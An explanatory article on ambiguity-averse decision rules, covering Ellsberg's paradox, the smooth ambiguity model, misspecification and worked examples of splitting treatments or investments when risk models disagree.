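# Splitting a deployment when risk models disagree: what ambiguity-averse decision rules recommend

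## The decision: dividing a deployment among options when risk models disagree

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and much of it assumes that the decision maker knows the odds or is willing to settle on some. A branch that developed after 1961 deals with choices where several credible accounts of the odds conflict. Anyone deploying something at scale can face this problem. For example, a health agency may have two treatments for the same disease, and two groups of epidemiologists who disagree about which is safer. It can give everyone the same treatment or split patients between the two. Whether splitting has any advantage, and in what proportion to split, depends on how the agency handles the disagreement.

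### Risk and ambiguity

Discussions of ambiguity aversion usually start with a thought experiment from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, all either red or black. One urn has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix, anywhere from no red balls to 100. A player names a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches.

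Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both red and black, they would rather bet on the 50–50 urn than the unknown one. No single set of probabilities fits their preferences for both colours. Preferring the 50–50 urn for red means treating red in the unknown urn as less likely than one half, and preferring it for black means treating black the same way, so the two probabilities would add up to less than one.

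Ellsberg gathered his own evidence informally, by asking colleagues. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that experimenters have since confirmed the same reluctance with a closely related single-urn version. The pattern violates the axioms of the statistician L. J. Savage, a set of consistency rules from which subjective probabilities follow. But Ellsberg found a number of thoughtful people, including Savage himself, who wanted to keep their choices after reflecting on the axioms, so the pattern doesn't look like a slip that people correct once someone points it out.

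The 50–50 urn involves only *risk*, meaning chance with known probabilities. The other urn adds *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. A person who prefers the 50–50 urn is ambiguity averse, and one who is indifferent between the urns is ambiguity neutral. Ellsberg thought ambiguity could be high even where information is plentiful, particularly where opinion and evidence conflict.

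### Where the disagreement comes from

Outside the laboratory, ambiguity often arises because experts disagree. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) describes a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets different answers. The manager may also judge how credible each expert is, for example by putting the chance that one expert is the best informed at 20 per cent. That figure is a guess with much less behind it than the known one-in-five chance of winning a lottery, so an ambiguity-averse manager will act on it more cautiously.

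More data would resolve only some of these disagreements. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample gets. Missing outcomes are the simplest case. Suppose a study scores health from 0 to 1, and a fifth of the patients drop out before anyone records their scores. If nobody knows why they left, the average for the whole population could lie anywhere in a range 0.2 wide. Enrolling ten times as many patients would not narrow that range if a fifth of them dropped out too. An analyst who assumes that the dropouts resembled the patients who stayed will get a different precise estimate from one who assumes that they left because they were getting worse, and the data cannot show which estimate is right.

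Climate science has the same problem on a larger scale. Several dozen groups run climate models that share their basic physics but differ in the processes they include and the approximations they use. According to Manski, nobody has been able to rank these models unambiguously or use the historical record to identify the best one. A government therefore has to consider all of them when choosing a policy.

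### A two-model example

An *option* is one of the alternatives a decision maker can deploy, such as a treatment, a technology or an AI system. A *risk model* is a probability model that assigns each option an expected welfare, where welfare is whatever the decision maker is trying to promote, such as years of healthy life. With two options, A and B, the *share* x is the fraction of the deployment that goes to B, and 1 − x goes to A. An allocation is a *split* if x is strictly between 0 and 1, and *all-in* if everything goes to one option. A split fixes the fractions in advance, so at x = 0.3 exactly 30 per cent of the deployment uses B. This differs from tossing a coin to decide which option everybody gets.

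Suppose there are two risk models, M1 and M2. The table shows expected welfare under each, first for the all-in allocations and then for any share x.

| | Everything on A | Everything on B | Share x on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10 | 4 | 10 − 6x |
| M2 | 2 | 7 | 2 + 5x |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. Under M1, for example, it is 10(1 − x) + 4x = 10 − 6x. These numbers already account for the chance events within each risk model, so the remaining uncertainty is about which model is correct. The decision maker's *model weights*, written μ, are subjective probabilities that each risk model is correct. Here they are one half each.

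Option A is better if model M1 is right, and option B is better if M2 is right. Manski points out that in choices like this, a planner who does not know which model is right cannot simply maximise welfare. The planner can only look for a reasonable way to choose.

### The benchmark: averaging never calls for a split

The most familiar way to choose, with roots in the eighteenth century, is to average over the uncertainty and take the allocation with the highest average. With equal weights that gives

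½(10 − 6x) + ½(2 + 5x) = 6 − 0.5x.

Putting everything on A is worth 6, putting everything on B is worth 5.5, and an even split is worth 5.75. The expression is a sloping straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end, and the planner puts everything on A.

Averaging over the models puts the whole deployment in one option even when the two are nearly tied. Let the weight on M1 be p instead of one half. Moving the whole deployment from A to B then loses 6 with probability p and gains 5 with probability 1 − p, for an expected change of 5 − 11p. If p is above 5/11, about 45.5 per cent, A gets everything, and if p is below 5/11, B does. So a planner who revises the weight on M1 from 46 per cent to 45 per cent moves the entire deployment from A to B. At exactly 5/11, all shares have the same expected value, so the planner has no reason to prefer a split to either extreme. Manski (2005),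 in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, shows more generally that when welfare is linear, a planner who averages in this way chooses a single treatment for everyone, except in the case of a tie.

All-in on A yields 10 or 2, depending on which risk model is right, while an even split yields 7 or 4.5. Many people will find it hard to accept that the benchmark gives no credit for the split's narrower range, so the split scores a quarter of a point lower. Daniel Bernoulli advised in 1738 that it is better to divide goods exposed to danger than to risk them all together. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) reviews the classic result that within expected utility theory, a taste for diversification amounts to a concave utility function, one on which each extra unit counts for less than the one before.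 Without that concavity, Bernoulli's reason for dividing the goods no longer applies.

Manski illustrates the point with an invented disease, x-pox, that is spreading worldwide. There are two hypotheses about the virus, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Treatment *a* saves everyone who receives it if the first is true, treatment *b* does the same if the second is true, and everyone on the wrong treatment dies. If a share x receives *b* and the rest receive *a*, the expected survival rate is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which rises with x. A planner who maximises expected survival therefore gives everyone *b* and accepts a 30 per cent chance that humanity dies out.

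Suppose instead that welfare is the logarithm of the survival rate, which falls without limit as survival approaches zero. The planner then maximises 0.7 log x + 0.3 log(1 − x), and the best share is x = 0.7. At least 30 per cent of humanity survives whichever hypothesis is true. Manski favours a curve of this general kind for x-pox but says he is unsure which one. This is a problem because the choice of curve determines the split.

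An argument for splitting because of ambiguity therefore has to depart from the benchmark. It can apply a concave function to welfare before averaging, as in the smooth ambiguity model, or not average at all. But even an ambiguity-neutral planner can have ordinary reasons to split, which are easy to mistake for caution.

Limited capacity is one reason a planner with no aversion to ambiguity might split a deployment. If the factories can make only enough of A for 60 per cent of the deployment, the averaging planner gives 60 per cent to A and the rest to B. Rising marginal costs can also lead to a split. Suppose that supplying A to a fraction 1 − x costs (1 − x)² in units of welfare, and supplying B to a fraction x costs x². Subtracting both costs from the average welfare of 6 − 0.5x gives a curve that peaks at x = 0.375, so the planner gives 37.5 per cent of the deployment to B and the rest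 to A.

Learning can also be a reason to split a deployment. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) considers adaptive diversification, in which a planner treats one group after another and early outcomes can guide later choices. Randomised clinical trials split patients between treatments for this purpose. But learning does not always require a split. In the two-model example, giving everyone A would soon show whether it yields about 10 or about 2, and that would settle the question about B as well. The argument for splitting is stronger when A is a standard treatment that everybody already understands and B is an innovation whose results can be learned only by trying it.

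### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic above works only if the deployment can be divided. A patient with x-pox takes one treatment and lives or dies, so only someone responsible for many patients can hedge.

It also depends on one unit's outcome not affecting another's. Vaccines against a contagious disease would break this assumption, because protecting one person also shields the neighbours, and welfare would then no longer be linear in x. Outcomes can still be correlated under this assumption. In x-pox, everyone given the wrong treatment dies, but no patient's treatment affects another patient.

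The most questionable assumption is that the list of risk models contains the true one. Decision theorists have commonly assumed this since Abraham Wald's work of 1950. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) divides uncertainty into risk, model ambiguity and model misspecification. Risk is uncertainty within a risk model. *Model ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model on the list is correct. *Model misspecification*, which the assumption rules out, is uncertainty about whether the correct model is on the list. With a panel of experts, each expert's forecast describes a risk, the disagreement among them creates model ambiguity, and the chance that they are all wrong is misspecification.

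With 100 balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn, there are 101 possible mixes, and the player can list every one, so the true mix cannot be missing from the list. To test how people respond when it might be missing, a problem called misspecification, Aydogan and colleagues had 125 university students bet on the colour of a card, with €20 at stake. Some decks contained one of two stated proportions of black cards, with unknown odds between them. Others probably contained one of the two but might contain some third, unstated proportion. On average, the students were willing to give up 8.4 per cent of their expected winnings to avoid the ambiguity, and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid the possible misspecification. A follow-up with risk professionals supported the distinction. People evidently do not treat misspecification as just more ambiguity, though this does not prove that a planner ought to care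 about it.

*Model ambiguity* and misspecification also differ in what more evidence could achieve. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a decision maker who faces only ambiguity as willing to commit to the list of models being adequate in the limit, while one who worries about misspecification allows that no feasible amount of information would make any model on the list the right one.

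Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-making under model misspecification* that if the true risk model may not be on the list, a weight of one half on M1 can no longer be the probability that M1 is correct. They suggest reading it as the probability that M1 is the best available approximation, which is a vaguer claim to bet on. The guarantee from an even split also weakens, because the split yields at least 4.5 in expectation if either M1 or M2 is true, but only 1.5 under an unlisted model in which A yields 2 and B yields 1.

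Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for a decision maker in this position. It scores each choice against every possible probability distribution, including ones that nobody has put forward, and takes the lowest score. Each distribution carries a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest risk model on the list:

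score of a choice = the minimum, over all distributions p, of [expected welfare under p + penalty for p's distance from the list].

The penalty raises the score under a far-fetched distribution, so such a distribution rarely sets the minimum. Without a penalty, the rule would judge each choice by the worst distribution anyone could imagine. If the penalty on distributions outside the list is infinite, the rule judges each choice by the worst risk model on the list.

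The adjustment can change a decision. When Ghirri and colleagues applied rules of this kind to climate policy, greater concern about misspecification led to stricter carbon budgets and less reliance on overshooting an emissions target and correcting later. That problem had a recognisably cautious direction. A planner choosing between A and B may not have one, since either option could fail in a way that nobody listed.

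## The smooth ambiguity model: how it scores a split

A planner who averages expected welfare over the risk models gives an allocation no credit for doing tolerably well under all of them. The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff and colleagues published in its final form in 2005, keeps the averaging but adds a step before it. Despite its name, it is a decision rule and not another risk model. To score an allocation, the planner

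1. works out its expected welfare under each risk model,
2. applies an increasing function φ to each of these figures, and
3. averages the results, using the model weights μ.

With two risk models, this gives

score = μ(M1) × φ(expected welfare under M1) + μ(M2) × φ(expected welfare under M2),

and the planner picks the allocation with the highest score.

If φ is a straight line, the extra step changes nothing. If φ is concave, an extra unit of welfare adds more to the score under a risk model where welfare is low than under one where it is high. In the two-model example with equal weights, suppose φ is the logarithm. Putting everything on A yields 10 or 2, and the logs of 10 and 2 average 1.50, the same score as a sure 4.47. An even split yields 7 or 4.5, which scores 1.72, the same as a sure 5.61. The even split now scores higher than putting everything on A, although its plain average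 is lower (5.75 against 6).

The original formula also applies a utility function u to the outcomes inside each risk model, to express ordinary attitudes to risk. The welfare figures in the example already include that step.

### Where φ comes from

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms about how a person chooses. Under one of them, the planner ranks lotteries (gambles with agreed odds) by expected utility, using the function u.

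Another axiom covers bets on which risk model is right, such as a contract that pays out if M1 is right and pays nothing if M2 is. The planner also ranks these bets by expected utility, but the probabilities are subjective (the model weights μ) and the utility function v may differ from u.

The remaining axiom connects ordinary options to these bets. Under any single risk model, an option is a lottery, so the planner can name a sure outcome that would be just as good. The axiom requires the planner to value the option the same as a bet that pays the equivalent sure outcome under each risk model.

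To compute φ at a given level of utility, we find the sure outcome that has that utility under u, then apply v to that outcome. In symbols, φ = v ∘ u⁻¹. The function is concave exactly when v is more concave than u, meaning the planner dislikes gambling on which risk model is right more than gambling on a lottery with the same odds and prizes.

The model also assumes that u and v stay fixed when the list of risk models changes. New evidence then changes μ, which represents an agency's beliefs, but not φ, which represents its attitude to ambiguity. The agency can therefore work out what a more cautious agency would do with the same evidence, or what it would do itself with better evidence.

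### Solving the two-model example

The exponential form φ(w) = −exp(−θw) is the easiest to work with. The minus sign in front makes it an increasing function, and θ is the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. With equal weights, the score of giving a share x to B is

−½ exp(−θ(10 − 6x)) − ½ exp(−θ(2 + 5x)).

Moving a little more of the deployment to B loses welfare at a rate of 6 if M1 is right and gains it at a rate of 5 if M2 is right. To compare the loss with the gain, the planner multiplies each by the slope of φ at the welfare level where it occurs. That slope is θ exp(−θw), so it is steeper where welfare is low. At the best split the two products are equal. The weights of one half and the factor θ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

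6 exp(−θ(10 − 6x)) = 5 exp(−θ(2 + 5x)).

Taking logarithms and collecting terms gives

θ(8 − 11x) = ln 1.2, and so x = (8 − ln 1.2/θ)/11.

The gap between welfare under M1 and welfare under M2 is 8 − 11x. The planner narrows this gap until it equals (ln 1.2)/θ, or about 0.18/θ, so a more ambiguity-averse planner tolerates a smaller gap.

| θ | Share on B | Welfare under M1 | Welfare under M2 | Average |
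|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 7.63 | 3.98 | 5.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 6.63 | 4.81 | 5.72 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 5.74 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

In the top row the formula would give B a negative share, which is impossible, so everything stays on A. B gets a share only when θ exceeds ln 1.2/8, or about 0.023. When everything is on A, welfare is 10 under M1 and 2 under M2, and φ is steeper at 2 than at 10 by a factor of exp(8θ). Shifting to B gains 5 under M2 for every 6 it loses under M1, so a small first share is worthwhile only if this factor exceeds 6/5, or 1.2. As θ grows without limit, B's share approaches 8/11, or about 0.73, which is also its share under the maxmin rule.

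A planner with θ = 0.1 values a fair coin toss between 10 and 2 at 6, because the odds are known. The same planner values all-in on A at only 5.22, although it also yields 10 or 2 with equal weights. At the switching point of θ = 0.023, the equivalent sure amount is 5.82, so anyone who would give up more than about 3 per cent of expected welfare to remove the uncertainty between M1 and M2 should split. A planner with θ = 1 would accept a sure 2.69 in place of all-in on A, which is extreme caution. If the agency measures welfare in months of healthy life instead of years, it must divide θ by twelve to stay equally cautious.

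The smooth rule also removes the sudden jump that averaging produces. With a weight of p on M1, B's best share, x, satisfies θ(8 − 11x) = ln[6p/(5(1 − p))]. With θ = 0.1, lowering p from 46 to 45 per cent raises B's share only from 0.71 to 0.74, whereas an averaging planner would move the whole deployment to B.

### A concave φ permits a split but does not guarantee one

The usual axiom of ambiguity aversion, as stated by Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, is that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The axiom does not imply that a mixture is best when one option is better than the other. In the two-model example, all-in on A and all-in on B tie when θ is about 0.074, and a roughly even split scores higher than both. When θ is 0.02, all-in on A scores higher than any mixture.

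More caution can also end a split. If A instead yields 10 under M1 and 5 under M2, while B yields 8 and 6, a planner who weights the models equally puts everything into A until θ reaches about 0.14, splits until θ reaches about 0.35, and then puts everything into B. M2 is the worse case even when everything goes to B, and B yields more than A under M2, so a planner who cares mostly about the worse case has no reason to keep any of A.

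The shape of φ matters too, not only its overall curvature. With a logarithmic φ, the original two-model example gives

6/(10 − 6x) = 5/(2 + 5x), and so x = 38/60 ≈ 0.63.

Now suppose the population has an additional source of welfare worth k, whichever risk model is right and whatever the planner does. The exponential planner's share does not change, because only the gap between M1 and M2 enters the formula. The logarithmic planner's share becomes (38 − k)/60, so when k is 38 or more, everything goes to A. The logarithm flattens as welfare rises, so a planner with a logarithmic φ behaves almost like an averaging one when welfare is high.

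Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only the linear and exponential forms have this indifference to background welfare, which they call constant ambiguity attitude. The property is convenient, but people may not have it. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido (2019) that rejected constant ambiguity aversion and found substantial evidence that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off.

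### X-pox, and two meanings of the same curve

In Manski's x-pox example, treatment *b* works with probability 0.7 and treatment *a* with probability 0.3. Under logarithmic welfare, the best share x for *b* solves 0.7/x = 0.3/(1 − x). This gives a 70–30 split, with each treatment's share equal to the probability that it works.

The other functions that Manski considers are more concave than the logarithm and give a more even split. If s is the survival rate, welfare of −1/s² gives *b* a share of 0.57, and −exp(1/s) gives it 0.55. These two functions and the logarithm all fall without limit as survival approaches zero, so they rule out an all-in allocation. With −exp(−θs), which does not fall without limit, everyone receives *b* unless θ exceeds 0.85, so a mildly concave function of this form still leaves a 30 per cent chance of extinction.

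This calculation has the same algebra as the smooth rule, with survival in place of expected welfare and the two hypotheses in place of M1 and M2. But Manski's function gives the value of different levels of population survival, whereas φ represents a planner's reluctance to rely on uncertain model weights. If Manski's function is concave, going from 30 per cent survival to none is a greater loss than going from 100 per cent to 70. That is true even when the odds are not in doubt, and Manski stipulates that everyone agrees on 0.3 and 0.7. Under the smooth rule, a planner could value each life equally, however many others die, and still split x-pox treatments because the 0.7 is only a guess.

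If somebody established that 0.7 was an exact frequency, like the odds of a well-tested roulette wheel, Manski's planner would still split, but the ambiguity-averse planner would not. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2012) explains that this is because learning the exact odds leaves a single risk model and returns the planner to ordinary expected utility. The two planners would also disagree about tossing a coin to choose one treatment for everybody.

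A planner who defends a split using Manski's curve therefore has to argue for a view about the value of a surviving population, which better evidence about the odds will not make obsolete, whereas one who relies on φ has to argue that the evidence is weak and should expect to split less as it improves. A planner may hold both views, in which case treating all of the curvature as ambiguity aversion would overstate θ. Manski does not describe the function as an attitude to risk, because he also uses it with minimax regret, a rule that puts no probabilities on the hypotheses.

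Under either reading, splitting means that some patients must accept a lower chance of survival. Each patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving with *b* and 30 per cent with *a*, so they would all take *b* if they chose for themselves.

### Can anyone observe φ and μ?

To use the smooth rule, a planner needs values for θ and the model weights, and one observed choice is not enough to determine both. In the original example with exponential φ, a share of 0.56 on B could come from a moderately cautious planner (θ = 0.1) who gives M1 a weight of 50 per cent, or from an extremely cautious planner (θ = 1) who gives M1 a weight of 84 per cent.

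A different choice can tell them apart. If B's yield under M1 rose from 4 to 7, the moderate planner would put everything on B, while the extremely cautious one would put 86 per cent there. But this works only if the observer already knows which risk models the planner is considering and what form φ takes. Without that knowledge the problem is harder. If φ is linear, the observer cannot work out the weights from the planner's choices, because any two sets of weights that give the same average probabilities lead to the same choices.

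The axioms solve the problem with bets on which risk model is right. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, objects that such bets are hard to find outside a laboratory. An investor who buys shares is betting on the returns, not on which probability law generates them. Klibanoff and colleagues had suggested using a verifiable event that stands in for the risk model. With a panel of experts, the event might be "expert A is the best informed", provided the planner would follow A's forecast on learning that this was true. That seems workable if a decisive trial is due, but less so if nobody can say what would show which expert is best informed.

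Epstein also questions whether the rule handles these bets sensibly. He imagines two urns, each holding one red ball and two that are blue or green. The mix of blue and green in the second urn is unknown, and a ball drawn from it determines the mix in the first. A blue draw makes both of the first urn's other balls blue, a green draw makes both green, and a red draw makes one blue and one green. Someone who dislikes ambiguity should be wary of betting on blue in either urn, and if anything more wary with the second, about which less is known. But if one treats the three possible make-ups of the first urn as the risk models, the axioms require ordinary expected utility for bets on the second urn. The rule then predicts caution only for bets on the first urn, about which the player knows more.

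Klibanoff and colleagues reply that Epstein's description leaves out part of the player's information. They treat a pair of draws, one from each urn, as the outcome, and the possible contents of the deciding urn as the risk models. A bet on the deciding urn is then an ordinary bet to which φ applies, and the player is cautious in betting on both urns, more so on the deciding one. Epstein had anticipated this reply and argued that if one may always add detail, no behaviour could refute the axiom about bets on risk models. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the player's information determines how much detail to include, and that an experimenter can test the axiom with physical urns.

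The argument matters in practice because it affects whether θ can be measured in one setting and used in another. In a larger version of the experiment, the deciding urn holds 60 balls marked blue or green, and the player learns that there are at least 20 of each. Betting on blue should now feel less ambiguous. In Epstein's description, the weights are symmetric before and after the news, so only a change in φ could explain the new behaviour, and φ would no longer be a stable trait. In the fuller description, the news rules out the most lopsided mixes, so μ becomes narrower and φ stays the same.

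The reply works for the urns, but a planner who lists M1 and M2 and gives each a weight of one half is using a coarse description like Epstein's. If the planner is unsure of those weights, some of what looks like a high θ may be that uncertainty. An estimate of θ made with one list of risk models should not be used directly in a calculation with another list.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, recover φ, the list of risk models and the weights from ordinary choices, without special bets, provided the planner believes some observable fact would reveal which risk model is right. In an urn experiment, that fact is the urn's make-up, which anyone can check afterwards. In an epidemic, it might be how fast the virus spreads and how long people stay infectious.

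Their method relies on the smooth score being a sum with one term for each risk model. The planner's preferences about what happens if M1 is right therefore do not depend on what would happen if M2 is right. Events within a single risk model do not separate in this way, because φ applies to their combined expected welfare. An observer can therefore identify which distinctions the planner regards as differences between risk models by finding the events that do separate.

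The condition is easiest to defend when the disagreement will eventually resolve. When the disagreement is about patients who dropped out of a study, Denti and Pomatto's approach could still apply if somebody might trace them. It does not apply if the planner cannot imagine any observation that would settle the question. Their theorem also does not cover a list of just two risk models, because it assumes that no single risk model has positive weight.

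Ozbek extends the approach to finite lists and to planners whose behaviour changes as they become better off. If such a planner stops splitting, φ may have flattened or the model weights may have shifted. Ozbek separates these explanations with small transfers of welfare. Transfers between outcomes in the same risk model reveal the odds within it, while transfers between outcomes in different models reveal the model weights and the local curvature of φ. Repeating both at several levels of welfare shows whether the weights or the curvature changed. If φ is linear, the two kinds of transfer look alike and the weights can't be identified. The full result also needs at least three risk models, so it doesn't cover the two-model example either.

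For investors, the data may already exist. *Identification of smooth ambiguity* (Polemarchakis, Selden and Song, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for identifying a person's smooth ambiguity preferences from their consumption and demand for financial assets. A health agency that chooses once between two treatments has no comparable record, so in practice it would have to set θ by considering hypothetical choices, such as those involving the sure amounts above.

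Even a careful measurement of caution may mix two worries. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) studies someone who suspects that each risk model is wrong and also distrusts the weights on the models. This person replaces the expected welfare under each risk model with a more pessimistic figure before applying an exponential φ, and a separate parameter governs each worry. If the two parameters are equal, only the weighted average of the risk models matters, so two risk models that disagree count the same as a single one halfway between them. If the parameters differ, the caution an observer sees blends the two, in proportions that depend on how much of an option's uncertainty comes from disagreement among the risk models.

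Hashidate shows that an observer can use this variation to estimate the two parameters separately, by comparing options that depend heavily on the disagreement with options that do not. Because of the same variation, a single θ fitted to one kind of option can give misleading results when applied to another.

All of this assumes that the planner judges an option within each risk model by its expected welfare or utility. Many banks and regulators instead use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, show that averaging expected shortfall over risk models can make an option look safer when the models disagree. Suppose a planner looks at the worst tenth of cases and faces a possible loss of 100. If every risk model puts the chance of the loss at 10 per cent,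 the expected shortfall is 100. If one model puts it at 20 per cent and another at zero, with equal weights, the overall chance is still 10 per cent, but the shortfalls are 100 and 0, which average 50. To avoid this, Van Oosten and Wang use the model weights and a separate measure of ambiguity attitude to construct a set of probability distributions, and judge the option by the worst expected shortfall in that set.

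## One well-understood option and one uncertain option

M1 and M2 disagree about both options, but risk models often agree about one. A hospital that has given the standard treatment to thousands of patients knows how well it works, while the evidence on a new drug may come from animal studies and a few small trials. Manski calls this a choice between a status quo treatment and an innovation. Let A be the status quo option, which yields the same welfare, a, under every risk model, and let B be the innovation, whose welfare, b, depends on which risk model is right. Giving a share x to B then yields a + (b − a)x.

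In the two-model example, each option did well under the model where the other did badly, so a split narrowed the gap between the yields under M1 and M2. If A's yield is instead the same under both models, the gap comes entirely from B and grows with B's share.

### When the newcomer gets a share

Manski proves a result about this case for a planner with a strictly concave welfare function, as in the logarithmic version of x-pox. The result also holds for the smooth rule with a strictly concave φ.

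If B's average welfare is no higher than A's, B's optimal share is zero. With any positive share of B, welfare varies across risk models and its average is no higher than A's. A concave function scores a varying welfare lower than a certain welfare with the same average, so any such split scores lower than A alone.

If B's average welfare is higher than A's and φ has no kinks, the best allocation includes some B. When everything is allocated to A, welfare is a under every risk model, so φ has the same slope under all of them. The first small share of B therefore raises the score in proportion to B's average advantage, and the curvature of φ does not yet matter. If allocating everything to B scores lower than allocating everything to A, the best allocation is a mix of the two.

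In the two-model example, B could get a share despite its lower average because it hedged A. An uncertain option cannot hedge a well-understood one, so it gets a share only if its average is better.

With a logarithmic function and two risk models, under which B yields b₀ (below a) or b₁ (above a), Manski derives the share exactly:

x = a(b̄ − a) / [(a − b₀)(b₁ − a)],

where b̄ is B's average yield. If the formula gives more than one, B gets everything. Suppose half of all patients recover on A, while on B either 30 or 80 per cent recover, with equal weights. Then B averages 0.55, and

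x = (0.5 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.42.

Overall recovery is then about 42 per cent if the pessimists are right about B and 62.5 per cent if the optimists are. The planner values this split the same as a certain recovery rate of 51 per cent, and using only B the same as a certain 49 per cent. The incumbent alone gives 50 per cent, so the exact share matters little.

The share of patients who get B depends heavily on the weight given to the pessimistic risk model. Some patients get B once that weight falls below 60 per cent, and all of them do once it falls below 36 per cent. In between, a split can be best even when giving everyone B scores higher than giving everyone A. At a weight of 42 per cent, for example, giving everyone B is worth a sure 0.53, but the planner does slightly better by keeping a quarter of the patients on A.

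The two risk models differ so much that very little evidence would end this split. If one trial patient takes B and recovers, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on the pessimistic model from 50 to 27 per cent, and everyone should get B. If that patient does not recover, the weight rises to 78 per cent, and everyone should get A. A planner who can run even a tiny trial first therefore has little use for the 42 per cent figure. It matters when the models disagree about something nobody can observe in time, such as a side effect that takes ten years to appear.

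More ambiguity aversion moves the deployment towards the incumbent. With the exponential φ, B's share in this example is 0.81/θ, so B gets everything when θ is below 0.81, 41 per cent when θ is 2, and 4 per cent when θ is 20. The share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. (Minimax regret, which ignores the weights, would give B 60 per cent.)

### Ambiguity aversion against risk aversion

The 2003 version of the working paper by Klibanoff and colleagues has two numerical examples in which an investor divides a dollar between an ambiguous asset and a better-understood one. The ambiguous asset pays $2 per dollar invested in a good state and $1 in a bad state. One risk model gives the good state a probability of three quarters, the other gives it one quarter, and the investor gives the two models equal weight. The better-understood asset is a safe one that pays $1.15 in the first example,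 and a risky one that pays $3 or $1 with known, even odds in the second. In both examples, the investor's ordinary risk aversion stays fixed while ambiguity aversion rises.

| Coefficient of ambiguity aversion | Share in the safe asset, rest in the ambiguous one | Share in the risky asset, rest in the ambiguous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
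| 200 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The coefficients look very large because φ applies to utility, and the investor's expected utility initially differs by only about 0.05 between the two risk models. A coefficient of 200 is extreme, but a coefficient of 20 makes φ roughly three times as steep under the worse risk model as under the better one, as a θ of 0.13 does in the two-model example.

Even so, the safe asset's share has almost stopped rising by then. An investor who believed only the worse risk model would put 68 cents in the safe asset and keep 32 in the ambiguous one, because the ambiguous asset pays $1.25 on average even under that model. It is better than the safe asset under both risk models, which differ only on how much better. This disagreement is milder than the one over Manski's newcomer, which is worse than the incumbent if the pessimists are right.

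In the other example, the risky asset pays $2 on average and the ambiguous asset pays $1.50. The investor holds some of the ambiguous asset anyway, because it may pay well when the risky asset does not. An investor with no ambiguity aversion and almost no risk aversion would put the whole dollar in the risky asset. If there is still no ambiguity aversion, raising the coefficient of risk aversion from 2 to 200 lowers the risky asset's share from 0.48 to 0.33.

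Ambiguity aversion should make an investor diversify less here, whereas risk aversion should make them diversify more. An investor who distrusts the odds on the ambiguous asset finds it a poorer diversifier and moves money back to the asset with known odds. An observer who ignored ambiguity aversion would underestimate the investor's risk aversion in this example and overestimate it in the example with the safe asset.

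### When more caution means more of the newcomer

Gollier (2009) shows in *Portfolio choices and asset prices* that greater ambiguity aversion does not always lead an investor choosing between a safe asset and an ambiguous one to hold less of the ambiguous one.

His explanation starts from a way of rewriting the smooth rule. At the best allocation, an ambiguity-averse investor holds the same portfolio as an ambiguity-neutral one who uses different model weights:

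adjusted weight of a risk model = its weight × the slope of φ at expected utility under that model, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

Since φ is steeper where expected utility is low, the adjustment shifts weight towards the risk models that give lower expected utility, and the shift is larger for a more ambiguity-averse investor. But the investor would not always want to hold less of the uncertain option under a worse model than under a better one.

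Gollier's counterexample has a safe asset that returns nothing and an uncertain asset with two possible distributions of returns, here called P and Q.

| | Weight | Returns and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | −100% (0.20), 0% (0.20), +100% (0.60) |
| Q | 5% | −100% (0.20), −25% (0.15), +75% (0.35), +125% (0.30) |

Both average a 40 per cent gain, but the returns are more spread out under Q. The investor starts with wealth of 2, and each unit of wealth above 3 counts for only 0.3.

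Under P the investor should put in exactly 1. The good outcome then brings wealth to 3, and further gains count for too little to justify the chance of losing everything. Under Q the investor should put in 1.33, because a 75 per cent gain brings wealth to 3 only at that amount. With 1 invested, expected utility is lower under Q (2.35) than under P (2.40), so ambiguity aversion adds weight to Q, under which the best investment is larger. The recommended investment stays at 1 until θ reaches about 20, when the adjusted weight on Q is about 13 per cent. It then rises to 1.20 at θ = 50 and approaches 1.33 as θ grows without limit.

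Gollier compares this to a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises because the higher price makes them poorer. He considers such reversals rare and gives conditions that rule them out. The simplest is that the risk models can be ranked by *monotone likelihood ratio*, meaning that for any two of them, the higher the return, the more probable it is under the better model relative to the worse one. P and Q fail this condition because Q makes both a 25 per cent loss and a 125 per cent gain more likely than P does.

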